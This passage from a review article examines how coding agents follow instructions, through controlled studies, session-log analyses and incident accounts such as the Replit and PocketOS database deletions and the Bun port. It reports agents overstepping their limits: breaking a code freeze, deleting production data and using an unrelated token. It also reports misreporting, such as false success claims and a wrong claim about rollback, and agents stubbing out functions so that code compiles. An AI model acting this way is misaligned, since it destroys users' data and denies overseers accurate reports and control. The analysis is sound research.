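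McMillan had not planned to study this decline, so another experiment would have to confirm it. Its cause is unknown. Agents write different kinds of code early and late in a task, which could explain part of the decline. An agent may also copy its own recent functions, so that one omission leads to more. This would resemble the self-conditioning that Sinha and colleagues found when they filled a model's history with errors.

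In longer sessions, a rule can disappear from the context. *Governance Decay* (2026) reports that agents' rule violations rose from 0% to 78% over four rounds of compaction, in which a model replaces earlier conversation with a summary. The violation rate depended on the model that wrote the summary, not the model that acted on it, which suggests that the summary omitted the rule. When the harness kept the oldest part of the conversation in full, violations stayed at zero. Compaction is unlikely to explain McMillan's result, since those sessions had a median of only 14 turns. Losing a rule this way matters most when a user typed it into the conversation, because a rule in a file remains on disk.

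### Rules that would stop the agent

Many open-source projects now have rules about AI contributions, often in a contributor guide or a separate policy file that harnesses don't load automatically. In *A First Look at Coding Agents' Compliance with AI Contribution Rules*, Yang, He and Zhou (2026) gave four agents 106 real issues from 49 such projects. The agents had to fix each issue and prepare the change for submission.

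The researchers first tested the agents on the unaltered project. In separate runs, they quoted the relevant rule in AGENTS.md. They also returned to agents that had broken a rule in the unaltered project, told them which rule and asked them to correct their submission. The table gives the lowest and highest compliance among the four agents.

| What the rule requires | Project left as it was | Rule quoted in AGENTS.md | After one round of feedback |
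|---|---|---|---|
| Disclose the use of AI | 17–40% | 20–77% | 55–97% |
| Run certain checks | 4–92% | 8–92% | 90–100% |
| Make no AI contribution | 0% | 0–10% | 0–23% |
| Leave a step to a human | 0% | No estimate | 0–33% |

Part of the problem was that agents didn't know the rules. When a rule was in a file that the harness doesn't load, they opened that file in only 12 of 347 runs (3.5%). Quoting the rule in AGENTS.md clearly increased disclosure for three of the four agents. Only direct feedback improved compliance with the required checks, although the paper's introduction attributes part of that improvement to quoting the rule.

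Agents rarely stopped even when they knew about the ban. With the ban quoted in AGENTS.md, GPT-5.5 refused in 3 of 30 runs and the other three agents never refused. After feedback, Claude Sonnet 4.6 withdrew its contribution in 7 of 30 runs, while GPT-5.5 never withdrew its own. According to the paper's abstract, agents never refuse under any condition. That is slightly too strong, but no agent refused without help.

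Agents usually obey prohibitions. In Huang and colleagues' tests, they broke rules that forbade something or set an upper limit 20.8% of the time, slightly less often than rules that required an action (23.8%). A ban on AI contributions is different because obeying it means abandoning the task the user has just assigned. An agent that continues may be putting the user's request ahead of the project's rule. That is defensible when nobody has said which takes priority, but the project's maintainers still receive a contribution they don't want.

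Some rules reserve a step for a human, such as "Ask before changing any command's options or output" in the earlier example of a search command. Teams use these rules to keep control of risky changes. In 37 runs without feedback, the four agents never left the reserved step to a human. The sample is small, so an agent that never complied in nine runs could still have a true compliance rate as high as a third. Where a violation would be unacceptable, having software block the step would be safer than relying on the file.

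### When obeying a rule lowers the score

Following a rule that doesn't suit the task can also reduce success. In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, Dhuri (2026) gave four agents the same 278-word rules file on small web-server projects. Overall, the agents passed 98.2% of hidden tests without the file and 90.9% with it. Almost all the loss came from Codex, whose pass rate fell from 99.0% to 67.7%, while the other three changed by less than 2.5 points.

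Two instructions in the file conflicted on these tasks. One was to protect against duplicate requests, and the other was to do exactly what the task asked. Codex added the protection, which the hidden tests were not written for, and the other agents left it out. Each agent ran only once per task and condition, so the result doesn't show how often Codex would do this again.

Agents attempted a forbidden action, such as calling a service they were not supposed to use, in 3 of 45 runs without the file and 2 of 45 with it. These attempts were too rare to show whether the file made a difference.

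### When the file is out of date

Developers often change code without changing the file that describes it. Shanto and colleagues found that 40.4% of the instruction files they analysed had only one recorded modification. Zarzycki found that developers had edited the instructions at least once in 81.8% of the popular projects that had them, but an edit doesn't mean that anyone reread the old lines. In the public repository of Codex, itself a coding agent, an AGENTS.md file told agents for 24 days to update a document that the developers had already deleted.

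That example comes from *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, in which Xu and Wu (2026) tested what agents do when the instruction file contradicts the existing code. They built 40 small Python projects, each with three to eight modules. In every project, all the existing code followed one set of conventions and the instruction file prescribed another. In one project, the code reported its progress through Python's logging system, but the file contained the older rule to use `print()`. The agent had to add a feature that involved four or five such choices, and the request described only the feature.

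There were 16 kinds of choice, and each appeared in both directions across the projects, so a model's preference for one convention could not decide the result. Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Codex with GPT-6 Sol each attempted every project four times, for 320 runs in total. In half of the runs, the researchers added one sentence to the user's personal instruction file, which the harness loads along with the project's own. In that sentence, they told the agent to follow the existing code wherever it disagreed with the documentation, and to list every disagreement in its final reply.

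Without the sentence, 90.1% of the agents' choices followed the outdated file and 4.2% followed the code. With it, 91.4% followed the code. The two agents dealt with the conflict in different ways:

| | Claude Code without the sentence | Claude Code with it | Codex without the sentence | Codex with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choices that followed the existing code | 7.5% | 94.4% | 0.8% | 88.3% |
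| Runs that reported the conflict | 79 of 80 | 80 of 80 | 2 of 80 | 80 of 80 |
| Runs that rewrote existing code | 0 | 0 | 20 of 80 | 0 |
| Runs that passed all tests | 100% | 100% | 78.8% | 100% |

Claude Code nearly always told the user about the conflict but then followed the file. In one reply, it listed four existing modules that used logging and other conventions and said they went against CLAUDE.md, treating the working code as wrong.

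Codex did more damage. In 20 of its 80 runs without the sentence, it changed existing modules to match the file, removing a median of 198 lines from nine files. The project's original tests then failed in 17 of those 20 runs. In one project, Codex replaced a data type with plain text constants, as the file prescribed, and the tests could no longer load the type they needed. In the other 60 runs, it followed the outdated file in its new code and left the old code unchanged. Only two of its 80 final replies mentioned that the file conflicted with the existing code.

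### Does the ranking of instructions explain it?

Xu and Wu attribute this behaviour to how the model receives each text. The harness presents the instruction file as an instruction, but the agent sees the code only as tool output, which developers train models to rank lower. If this is right, agents should follow the file even after they notice the conflict, and an instruction that favours the code should reverse the result. The experiment confirmed both predictions.

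Other explanations lead to the same predictions, however. An agent might prefer a direct command such as "Use `print()`", wherever it appears, to an example such as a module that uses logging. It might also take the file as a statement of what the team wants from now on. Either explanation would also account for how a new instruction to follow the code changed the agent's behaviour.

The researchers did not isolate the effect of ranking, which would have required keeping the words the same and changing only how they reached the agent. For example, the agent could have found the rule in an ordinary document, so that it came in as tool output. They also did not test phrasing the rule in the instruction file as a description, such as "This project uses `print()`." Claude Code introduces the file with an emphatic order to obey it and Codex does not, yet Codex followed the file slightly more often.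 This shows that the emphasis is unnecessary, but both harnesses still deliver the file as an instruction.

Claude Code followed the file less than half of the time on choices about how to store amounts of money and how to read configuration settings, which fits poorly with a strict ranking. The file had the same status for these choices as for the others, so the agent seems to have also weighed the consequences of a wrong choice, at least in some cases. The ranking may well contribute to the behaviour, but the experiment does not show how much.

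The added sentence both gave the code priority and asked for a list of conflicts. Claude Code was already reporting conflicts without the sentence, so giving the code priority must have made the difference. Codex had hardly ever reported a conflict, so being told to look for them may also have helped it.

### When the file is right and the code is old

Nothing in the 40 projects indicated to the agent whether the instruction file or the code was out of date. Suppose a team decides to replace `print` with logging and adds the new rule to AGENTS.md before changing any of the existing modules. The file and the code would again disagree, but the file would be right. Xu and Wu's sentence would lead the agent to write more of the `print` calls that the team wants to remove. The study included only outdated files, so it measured the sentence's benefit but not this harm.

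For the same reason, the 90.1% is not simply an error rate, since a human programmer who joined such a project might also follow the written rule and mention the discrepancy, as Claude Code did. Rewriting nine files that nobody had asked to change is harder to defend, whichever source was right. Asking the agent to report conflicts is useful in both situations, because a developer can then correct whichever source is wrong.

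The projects were also much tidier than real ones, with completely consistent code. The instruction file was wrong about every choice the agent had to make, whereas a real one is usually right about most things. In a project with thousands of files, an agent may never open the modules that contradict the instruction file. It may also find that half the modules use `print` and half use logging, so an instruction to follow the existing code doesn't settle which to use.

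## Records of everyday use and what developers report

In the experiments so far, researchers chose the tasks and wrote the instructions. Records of everyday use cover the tasks developers give to agents in their own work and the messages they send, including when something goes wrong. These records are weaker evidence about causes, because people rarely repeat a real task with different wording. The records also cover only people who agreed to share their work.

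### How often users correct an agent

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) describes the collection that supplied the real requests for RealSWE. The collection has almost 18,000 sessions from 707 public projects, more than three times as many sessions as the first release in April. The developers had all installed a tool from the company Entire that records their sessions and links them to the code they commit (save to the project's history). A turn is one message from the user and everything the agent does in response.

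In sessions with Claude Code, users interrupted the agent in 4.5% of turns and objected to its work in another 45.7%. In one session, the agent announced a successful fix, and the user replied with a screenshot of the feature still broken. In another, a user asked the agent to update a README file, but it started running installation commands. The user stopped it and repeated the request word for word.

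This doesn't mean that agents fail half the time. A message counts as an objection even if it only adds information missing from the user's first request, and first requests in SWE-chat usually leave out the desired behaviour. Some interruptions are also part of normal review. The step in which an agent presents its finished plan makes up 0.1% of all tool calls but 14.7% of the last calls before an interruption, so users often stop the agent just before it starts editing. Agents asked for clarification in only about 3% of turns.

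Most sessions seem to end well. A language model rated each session from 0 to 100, and 87.5% scored at least 50, with an average of 73.2. But a session enters the collection only if the developer commits something, so the collection leaves out failures that made developers give up and discard everything. The share of sessions abandoned this way is unknown, but Baumann and colleagues calculate that if it were 20% of all sessions and each deserved a zero, the average would be 58.6.

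About 59.4% of the code that agents wrote ended up in a commit. People deleted most of the rest, and in a manual check of 100 deletions, 92 did not reappear in the commit in any form. In the April release, 44.3% of agent-written code ended up in a commit. Agents may have improved, but the collection also changed. The number of projects more than tripled, and the share of sessions using Claude Code fell from 85% to 69%. Entire's own project still supplies about 16% of the sessions.

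Comparisons between ways of working are even harder to interpret. The median cost was $2.71 per 100 committed lines when the agent wrote more than 99% of the committed code, and $0.92 when the user and the agent both wrote some. Shared work looks cheaper partly because the line counts include lines people typed themselves, which add no agent fees. Sessions in which the agent wrote none of the committed code still show a cost of $1.33 per 100 lines.

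### What users object to

Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, studied why users push back. They combined an early version of SWE-chat with sessions that developers had published using another tool, SpecStory, for 20,574 sessions in total up to April 2026. GPT-5.4 picked out episodes in which a user seemed to object to something the agent did. In a second pass, it discarded almost half because the conversation didn't support the supposed objection, which left 16,118 episodes. Two experts checked 200 of these and judged 93% to be genuine.

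An episode can involve more than one problem, so the shares below add up to more than 100%.

| Problem | Share of episodes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Broke an explicit instruction | 38.3% | Turned a small change to one database column into a full migration workflow |
| Misread what the user wanted | 27.0% | Asked for pagination, built endless scrolling instead of separate pages |
| Misreported its own work | 22.6% | Announced a successful upload that had failed |
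| Wrote faulty code | 17.8% | Broke the build |
| Misdiagnosed the project | 11.6% | Treated a fault in one file as a cache problem |
| Went beyond the request | 10.2% | Took a question as permission to edit code |
| Ran a faulty command | 2.9% | Ran a check against the wrong target |

Violated instructions were more than twice as common as faulty code, but part of this gap comes from what users bother to write down. A developer who sees a small bug may fix it without mentioning it in the conversation, but is more likely to reply when the agent breaks a rule.

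GPT-5.4 attributed 36.5% of the episodes to the agent not following an instruction it had clearly received, 15.4% to an unclear or incomplete request, and 4.3% to the loss of something from earlier in the conversation. These shares are rough, because its labels for the cause matched the experts' in only 72% of a sample, and it could not determine a cause in 26.9% of the episodes. Still, a better first request can prevent only some of these problems. RealSWE measured the gain from stating the desired behaviour, which many of these users had already done.

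Failure rates from session logs depend heavily on the definition of failure. Tang and colleagues counted only clear breakdowns with quoted evidence, each of which could span several turns, and found about one for every 20 turns in terminal sessions, most of which came from SWE-chat. Baumann and colleagues counted any correction as an objection and found one in almost every second turn.

Among episodes whose resolution was visible in the conversation, 91.5% ended with the agent fixing the problem after the user objected, and 3% with the agent correcting itself. Because the definition counted an episode only if the user had objected, the data exclude most of the mistakes that agents caught by themselves.

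From February 2025 to April 2026, episodes became less frequent per turn, but broken instructions and false reports made up a growing share of them. That share would also grow if coding mistakes declined faster, so agents may not have broken more instructions. In 90.5% of episodes, the user lost only time and trust. Agents did damage that was hard to reverse in 11 of the 16,118 episodes.

### Whether maintainers would merge the code

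Users in these sessions judge work they asked for themselves. Outside contributions face a stricter test, because a project's maintainers must be willing to merge them. In its merge study, METR (2026) had four maintainers from three projects in SWE-bench Verified review 296 changes written by agents and 47 written by people, without telling them which were which. The projects had merged all 47 human changes years before, but the maintainers accepted only 68% of them.

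That low figure shows how much such decisions vary, so METR divided the agents' acceptance rates by 68%. If maintainers accepted a model's changes on 34% of tasks, the model would score 50%. After this adjustment, acceptance was on average 24 percentage points below the pass rate on the tests, compared with 35 points before it.

Maintainers gave three main reasons for rejecting a change that had passed the tests: it didn't fix the problem, it broke other code, or its quality was poor, for example because it was wordy or ignored the project's standards. Quality was a bigger problem for GPT-5 than for the Claude models. The improvement from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 was mostly in quality.

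METR told the maintainers to ignore missing tests in their reviews, which helped the agents. But each agent had only one attempt, whereas a human contributor would normally get comments and revise the change. METR thinks better prompting could solve many of the quality problems, but it did not test this. The newest model in the study was Sonnet 4.5, so the gap may be different in size today.

### Success rates inside OpenAI

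Companies can see more of the work than public logs contain, including tasks that agents never finished. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) is the company's study of how coding agents speed up its own research. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives its estimates of how often agents completed a task without human help:

| Estimated time for a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
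|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed which tasks they gave to agents, so the increase is not purely a gain in ability. The choice of tasks could also explain why success falls so little with length, since researchers may hand over a long task only when they expect the agent to manage it. Under the half-life formula, a task twice as long would have a 21% chance of success (0.46 squared), well below the observed 35%.

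The type of task mattered even more. From August to mid-October, agents succeeded without help on 79% of tasks that involved watching training runs for problems, but on only 25% of those that involved writing code to run models and serve them to users. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, says agents failed 75% of the second group, which overstates the failures because the 75% includes tasks an agent completed after a person stepped in. Such help is common. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* reports an earlier OpenAI finding that more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had needed at least one human intervention. Including those tasks would have more than doubled the unassisted success rate for tasks of that length.

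This also helps explain why the rates look low beside METR's time horizons. METR's tasks are self-contained, while work inside a company often depends on knowledge that nobody has written into the request. METR's estimate of about 11 hours for GPT-5.6 Sol's 50% horizon therefore doesn't mean that agents at OpenAI will complete most tasks of two to four hours.

### Instructions the user never sees

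Users write little of the text that guides an agent. In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Paixão, Tavares and colleagues (2026) measured the rest. They installed 1,886 releases of Claude Code, Codex, Gemini CLI, Qwen Code and OpenCode, gave each the same short prompt in an empty folder, and recorded the first request it sent to its main model.

In the latest releases, these requests ranged from about 29,000 characters for OpenCode to 125,000 for Qwen Code. The test prompt was only 21 characters long, less than 0.1% of each request. A prompt of 1,427 characters, the average in RealSWE's sample, would make up between 1% and 5%. The prompt may still have a large influence despite its small share, because it contains the task.

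Much of the rest is outside the system prompt, which is probably where someone looking for instructions would start. In Claude Code, tool descriptions take up 77% of the request. The description of one tool, which coordinates several agents, is longer than all of Claude Code's ordinary instructions combined, and Claude Code sends it even when the user doesn't need the tool.

The text also changes without any action by the user. About 29% of updates altered an instruction or a tool, usually by only 1% or 2% of the text, but a few changes were very large. One release of Claude Code replaced 18 tool descriptions with one tool for finding others, which cut the request from about 78,000 characters to 20,000. The next release restored the descriptions a day later. Claude Code's policy on code comments changed five times. For a long period the model was told in capital letters not to add any comments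 unless asked, but in recent releases it is told to match the amount of commenting in the existing code. An experiment like McMillan's, which counted how often agents added a required comment, could therefore produce different results with another release.

Paixão and colleagues did not test how these changes affect an agent's work. They cite a study of 35 releases of Qwen Code, all with the same model, in which tokens per task rose by about 70% without a matching gain in resolved tasks. That study compared whole releases, so the extra tokens may come from other parts of the harness.

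The researchers looked for the reasons behind the changes in four of the agents, whose source code is public. Developers had explained why they changed the instructions in only 48% of cases. The most common reason they gave was to correct or steer the model's behaviour. One Gemini CLI change, for example, was meant to stop the agent from editing code when the user had only asked a question, a problem that also appears in Tang and colleagues' table.

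Built-in instructions also affect what researchers can learn about the pull requests that agents submit. The share that projects accept would be a useful check on METR's result, but researchers first have to identify the agents' work. The AIDev dataset of agent pull requests relies on a line crediting Claude as co-author to identify Claude Code's work. All but one of the 493 recorded Claude Code releases included an instruction to add this line. OpenCode dropped a similar instruction in August 2025, and the other three agents had none. Some projects also forbid crediting an AI. An acceptance rate based on such markers leaves out an unknown number of pull requests and may compare agents that label their work at different rates.

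### The complaints about Claude Code in spring 2026

A change in built-in wording was part of a public dispute in 2026, when users complained for weeks that Claude Code had become worse. In April, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three changes:

- On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium. It reversed this on 7 April.
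- On 26 March, it released an update that was meant to clear old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. Because of a bug, the harness went on deleting earlier reasoning at every turn, which made the agent forgetful and repetitive. Anthropic fixed this on 10 April.
- On 16 April, it added a length limit to the system prompt. It removed the limit on 20 April.

Only the last of these was a change of wording. Anthropic instructed the model to "keep text between tool calls to ≤25 words" and to keep final replies under about 100 words unless the task needed more. The company had tested this instruction for several weeks and seen no loss. When it later removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of tests, one test showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7.

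The limit affects the model's style, and it also restricts what the model writes while it is still working. Anthropic notes that Opus 4.7's wordiness makes it better at hard problems, so the loss is plausible. But the evidence for the size of the loss is thin, because Anthropic gives no margin of error, does not name the test, and chose this result from several. It also attributes the loss to the limit "in combination with other prompt changes". The complaints had started in early March, well before the limit existed, so wording can't explain most of them.

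No single developer could have measured such a small effect, because having an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 80% to 77% success on one task would take about 2,900 runs with each wording. Anthropic had trouble at first distinguishing the complaints from the usual variation in feedback. Its users were right that something had changed, but they could not know what.

InfoQ (2026) reports that a Reddit user found the length instructions still in the system prompt after Anthropic had announced their removal. Paixão and colleagues' collection of captured requests covers Claude Code releases from that period, so other researchers could check the user's report.

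### What developers believe about prompting

In *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control*, Huang, Reyna and colleagues (2025) watched 13 experienced developers use agents for 45 minutes each and surveyed 99 others between August and October 2025. "Vibe" refers to "vibe coding", which means trusting the agent's code without reviewing it carefully. All 13 developers they watched kept control of the design, the code or both. The nine who watched the code most closely were all working in their own field, and they reviewed every change. Survey respondents reported modifying the agent's code about half the time. They still enjoyed the work, rating their enjoyment relative to programming without an agent at 5.1 out of 6.

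This does not necessarily conflict with SWE-chat, where agents wrote nearly all of the committed code in 41% of sessions, because developers can review code they didn't write. That share rose from under 20% in February 2026 to more than 50% in recent months. Of the nine developers who reviewed everything, five made their corrections by sending the agent another message. In SWE-chat, too, users objected about as often when the agent wrote nearly everything as in other sessions. Baumann and colleagues call these sessions "vibe coding", but they measured who wrote the code, not how closely anyone read it.

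On prompting, 12 of the 13 developers and 43 of the 99 survey respondents mentioned the need for clear context and explicit instructions. The survey question was open-ended, so the other 56 did not necessarily disagree. Some of their habits have a rough counterpart in the experiments:

| Habit | Closest measured effect |
|---|---|
| Give explicit instructions | On bug reports in RealSWE, stating the desired behaviour was worth about 8 points, and other details added little |
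| Name the relevant files and variables | On LoLBench, a list of files and interfaces raised Opus 5 from 14% to 34% |
| Plan before writing code | Telling an agent to plan first brought no clear gain in several studies |
| Write standing rules | Models followed 72% to 86% of the applicable rules in Harness-IF |

The experiments don't fully match how the developers worked. The list on LoLBench came from the finished solution, so it contained more than a developer would normally know in advance. In the planning experiments, the agent worked from its plan without human help, while most of the observed developers wrote the plan themselves or revised the agent's draft. Their confidence in planning may be justified because a person catches mistakes at that stage, which a sentence added to the instructions can't do. One developer gave an agent a long plan and told it to carry out only the first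 step, which limits how far an early mistake can spread. None of the experiments described above tested this approach.

The survey's respondents are not typical developers. Huang, Reyna and colleagues invited 4,141 people who had been active in AI-related projects on GitHub, and 249 replied. People who had tried agents and given up were unlikely to be among them. Many respondents valued agents for making them more productive, but the survey did not measure their productivity. The paper cites a randomised trial in which experienced open-source developers took 19% longer when they were allowed to use AI. The respondents may still be right, since that trial used tools from early 2025, but it shows that feeling faster is not sufficient evidence of being faster.

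Everyday experience is also a poor way to learn which wording works, because an agent's results vary even when the wording stays the same. A developer who rewords a failed request and then succeeds may credit the new wording, when resending the original might have worked just as well.

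## Reports of serious incidents and of very large jobs completed

Tang and colleagues found that agents did damage that was hard to reverse in 11 of the 16,118 episodes in the session logs they studied. Events this rare are hard to study statistically, so most of the evidence comes from accounts by people affected by the accidents. The largest successes are also reported as individual cases, usually by the people who ran the project.

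### Replit, July 2025

Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for people who run software companies, spent part of July 2025 building an application with an agent from Replit, a service for writing and hosting programs. He posted about the work on X as he went. After about a week he declared a freeze, which barred the agent from changing anything without his permission. The application's live database held records on about 1,200 executives and almost as many companies.

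During the freeze the agent ran a database command that wiped those records. When Lemkin asked why, it replied that it had seen empty query results and "panicked". It also told him that a rollback couldn't restore the database, but he tried one and it worked.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, replied that the deletion was unacceptable and should never have been possible. The agent was doing development work but could write to the production database, which real users depend on. Replit began automatically separating development and production databases and said it was working on a mode in which the agent can plan and discuss but not change anything.

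### PocketOS, April 2026

PocketOS makes reservation software for car-rental businesses. Its agent ran in Cursor, a coding tool made by Anysphere, and used Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. Railway, a hosting company, stored the data. Press reports confuse these companies' roles. Mallett (2026), in *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database*, calls Cursor "operated by Anthropic", but Anthropic only supplied the model. Mallett also reports a 30-hour outage, but PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, wrote that he had gone more than 30 hours without a clear answer from Railway about recovery, and by then his customers were already working from an old backup.

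The AI Incident Database dates the deletion to 24 April. Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, gives this order of events:

- The agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a copy of the system for testing, when it met a credential that didn't match.
- It decided to fix this by deleting a volume, the storage on Railway that holds a database. Nobody had asked it to delete anything.
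- It looked for a token (a key that lets a program act on an account) and found one in a file unrelated to the task.
- It sent Railway a single delete request. The volume held the production data, and Railway kept the volume's backups inside the volume, so both disappeared. This took nine seconds.

Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, and he says nothing warned him that it could also delete volumes. Railway (2026) describes it as a long-lived token, found on a developer's machine, with permissions for the whole account, which is consistent with its being able to delete volumes.

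After the deletion, the agent listed the rules it had broken. One was a blunt order never to guess, and another forbade "destructive/irreversible git commands" unless the user asked for them. The second rule did not literally apply, because the agent sent a request to a hosting service and ran no git command. But the agent treated the deletion as a worse case of what the rule forbade, and a human colleague would surely have seen it that way too.

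Crane first restored a three-month-old backup and helped customers rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Railway then recovered the database, and Abdelwahab, writing for the company, reports that PocketOS has all its data back. Crane's account predates the recovery, so articles that quote it can make the loss look permanent.

The immediate deletion was expected behavior. In the support thread *Postgress volume lost*, about a volume deleted on 13 April, a Railway employee explains that deletions through the API are immediate and permanent, as the documentation states. Only deletions made in the web dashboard could be undone, within 48 hours. After the PocketOS accident, Railway extended this 48-hour window to API deletions.

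### The 48,000 files, September 2026

The third accident is less well documented. The developer described it in a Reddit post that has since disappeared, so the main remaining sources are press reports such as TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’*. Antipov (2026) notes in *«Я кое-что сломал». Claude признался после удаления 48 тысяч файлов* that nobody had independently confirmed the size of the loss.

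The developer was using Claude Code to repair software that analyses historical stock-option data. According to InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026), the agent was supposed to copy the files it needed, fix and test the copies, and leave the original working environment alone. Ten of the eleven repair tasks went well. The eleventh was to rebuild the "mirror", the set of copies the agent used to test its fixes.

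An existing script couldn't refresh the mirror in place, so the agent wrote its own script to delete the old mirror first. The mirror contained 614 junctions, which are Windows links that look like ordinary folders but lead elsewhere on the disk, in this case to the live project. The script followed them and deleted the files it found there. It deleted 55,550 files in 103 seconds, 7,332 from the old mirror and 48,218 from the live project.

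The agent then told the developer to stop and read, because it had broken something. By then the script had finished and had also damaged the project's git folder. Git could still list thousands of file names but no longer had their contents, and the developer had no current copy on another machine.

Other users have reported similar accidents, in which an agent deletes the wrong files while cleaning up temporary ones. In *Claude CLI deleted my entire home directory! Wiped my whole mac*, the command was `rm -rf tests/ patches/ plan/ ~/`, where `~/` is the user's home folder. Willison (2026) quotes OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux on "a handful of reports" of GPT-5.6 deleting files. Most often, the model had tried to redefine `$HOME`, the variable that holds the location of the home folder, to point to a temporary folder, and then deleted the real home folder by mistake. Codex was typically running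 with full access and no sandbox, the software barrier that limits which files a command can touch.

### Whether a clearer instruction would have helped

The three main accidents had different causes, although the headlines are alike:

| | Instruction | Technical cause | Excessive access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replit | A clear freeze, which the agent broke | Development work and live users shared a database | The agent could write to live data |
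| PocketOS | A rule against guessing, which the agent broke, and a rule on destructive commands that named only git | The volume held both the production data and its backups, and deletion was immediate | A token for web domains could delete anything in the account |
| 48,000 files | A clear order to leave the originals alone, which the agent seems to have been trying to follow | The script followed links out of the folder it was meant to clear | The agent's commands could delete the only current copy of the project |

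Lemkin's instruction was very clear, but a freeze is a standing rule, and even the best model on Harness-IF broke about one applicable rule in seven. Repeating the rule in capital letters might improve the odds, but the agent would still eventually cause another accident if it kept its access to live data. Crane mentions an earlier case in which a Cursor user typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING", and the agent acknowledged the instruction and then ran more commands. A Cursor employee attributed that case to a bug in Plan Mode, which is supposed to restrict what the agent can do, so software restrictions can fail too.

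At PocketOS, a more specific rule might have worked. "If a credential fails, stop and tell me" describes the situation the agent was in, whereas "never guess" requires the agent to notice that it is guessing. But someone would have had to foresee that situation, and the agent, which had already broken one rule, might have broken this one too.

Repeating the prohibition probably wouldn't have saved the 48,000 files, because the agent apparently didn't realise it was touching the originals. Zhao and colleagues would call this an unchecked assumption. The agent needed to be told that the mirror contained links into the live project, and that it should remove those links without following them. An instruction to list the files before deleting them could also have helped. Files reached through a junction appear under the mirror's own path, so the list might have looked harmless, but it would have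 contained more than seven times as many files as the mirror held, which would have been a warning.

An agent's explanation of an incident is weaker evidence than a record of what it did, such as the request that deleted the PocketOS volume. Lemkin and Crane both asked their agents for explanations, but the model writes its answer after the event, when the user is plainly upset and wants a confession. The answer can be wrong about simple facts, as the Replit agent's was about the rollback.

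### The port of Bun

Bun is a program that runs and packages JavaScript code. In May 2026 its creator, Jarred Sumner, used Claude Code to translate its 535,496 lines from the programming language Zig to Rust. Eleven days after he started, the new version passed the full test suite on every platform, and Sumner merged it.

In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) discloses that he works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, and that he used a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5. He therefore has a conflict of interest, but outsiders can check parts of his account. He writes that Claude Code has run on the Rust version of Bun since June. Willison (2026) found a Bun version number in his own copy of Claude Code that was higher than that of any official release, which supports this claim.

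The job suited agents unusually well. The old code already defined almost everything the new code should do, and Sumner asked for a close translation, leaving improvements for later. The tests were in a third language, TypeScript, so they could check both versions. On Linux they made almost 1.4 million checks. No test was skipped or deleted, and Sumner verified by hand that they were running. On Multi-step SWE, Fable 5.1 also did far better on tasks where the program's output had to stay the same.

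Before the agents wrote any Rust, Sumner also spent three hours with Claude working out a guide for translating common patterns. A second document recorded how long each piece of data must stay in memory, which Rust requires programmers to make explicit. Agents checked both documents for faults, and Sumner read them himself. He then tried the process on 3 of the 1,448 files.

In the full run, one agent translated a file, two others looked for faults, and another applied the corrections. The reviewers saw only the change, not the first agent's reasoning, and were told to assume the change was wrong. At the peak, 64 agents worked in four separate copies of the project. Once the whole program had been translated, the agents worked on the compiler's list of about 16,000 errors, and then on the failing tests. The number of failing test files fell from 972 to 23 in two days.

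Sumner watched the agents for most of the 11 days. When something went wrong, he usually changed the instructions and let them redo the work. Two minutes into the first full run, agents in the same folder started disrupting each other's work with commands such as `git reset --hard`, which discards uncommitted changes. He then banned every git command except those for committing a specific file. Later, when he asked for all the parts to compile, agents replaced troublesome functions with empty stand-ins. He told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph-long comment to justify it, and the stand-ins stopped appearing within a few hours.

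Both changes of wording seem to have worked, though there was no comparison group. Another agent enforced the second change, whereas a rule in AGENTS.md normally has no agent enforcing it. Sumner writes that he needed "stronger isolation than 'please'" for tests that could exhaust the machine's memory, so he had the operating system limit what each test could use. The machine still crashed several times. The crashes wasted time but didn't destroy any customer's data, because the agents were working on a separate branch, a version of the code that nobody was using yet.

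The port succeeded even though the agents made mistakes. It took 6,502 commits, not counting merges. Even if each commit independently had a 99.9% chance of containing no lasting error, the chance that none of them contained one would be only about 0.15%. The port introduced 19 known regressions (things that had worked before and now broke), all since fixed. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. In one case, the translation kept a necessary step inside a check that Rust removes from release versions, so the feature worked in debug versions but broke for users.

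The AI work would have cost about $165,000 at list prices. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year. The "one engineer" had written the original program and followed the work closely.

### What single cases can prove

A single case is enough to prove that an outcome is possible. The PocketOS accident showed that a team can lose a database through a token for managing domains, a risk it might otherwise have ruled out. Cases also show how bad an accident can get and how fast. The PocketOS deletion took nine seconds, too little time for anyone reading along to stop it. Likewise, the Bun port shows that agents can complete a job of half a million lines.

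We can't estimate from these reports how often such things happen. Three accidents are consistent with a risk of one in a thousand runs or one in a hundred million, and the cases that become public are not a representative sample. The Reddit post about the 48,000 files drew more than 1,400 replies in five days, attention that a successful cleanup doesn't get. Reports of successes are selective too. A few days before the merge, Sumner gave "a very high chance all this code gets thrown out completely", in a comment that the Hacker News user legerdemain quotes. If he had thrown it out, there would probably be no detailed article about how the agents did it.

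Collections of incidents have the same limit. Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* counts 188 cases in which AI agents caused damage with no attacker involved. Cyera sells data-security software, including a product for guarding agents, and its list covers agents of every kind, not just coding agents. The list is useful for finding cases to investigate, but calculating an accident rate would also require the number of runs in which agents had similar access and nothing went wrong. The companies that operate the agents are best placed to count those runs, but Sottiaux gave no such number with the "handful of reports."

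## Trials of measures that make agents more dependable

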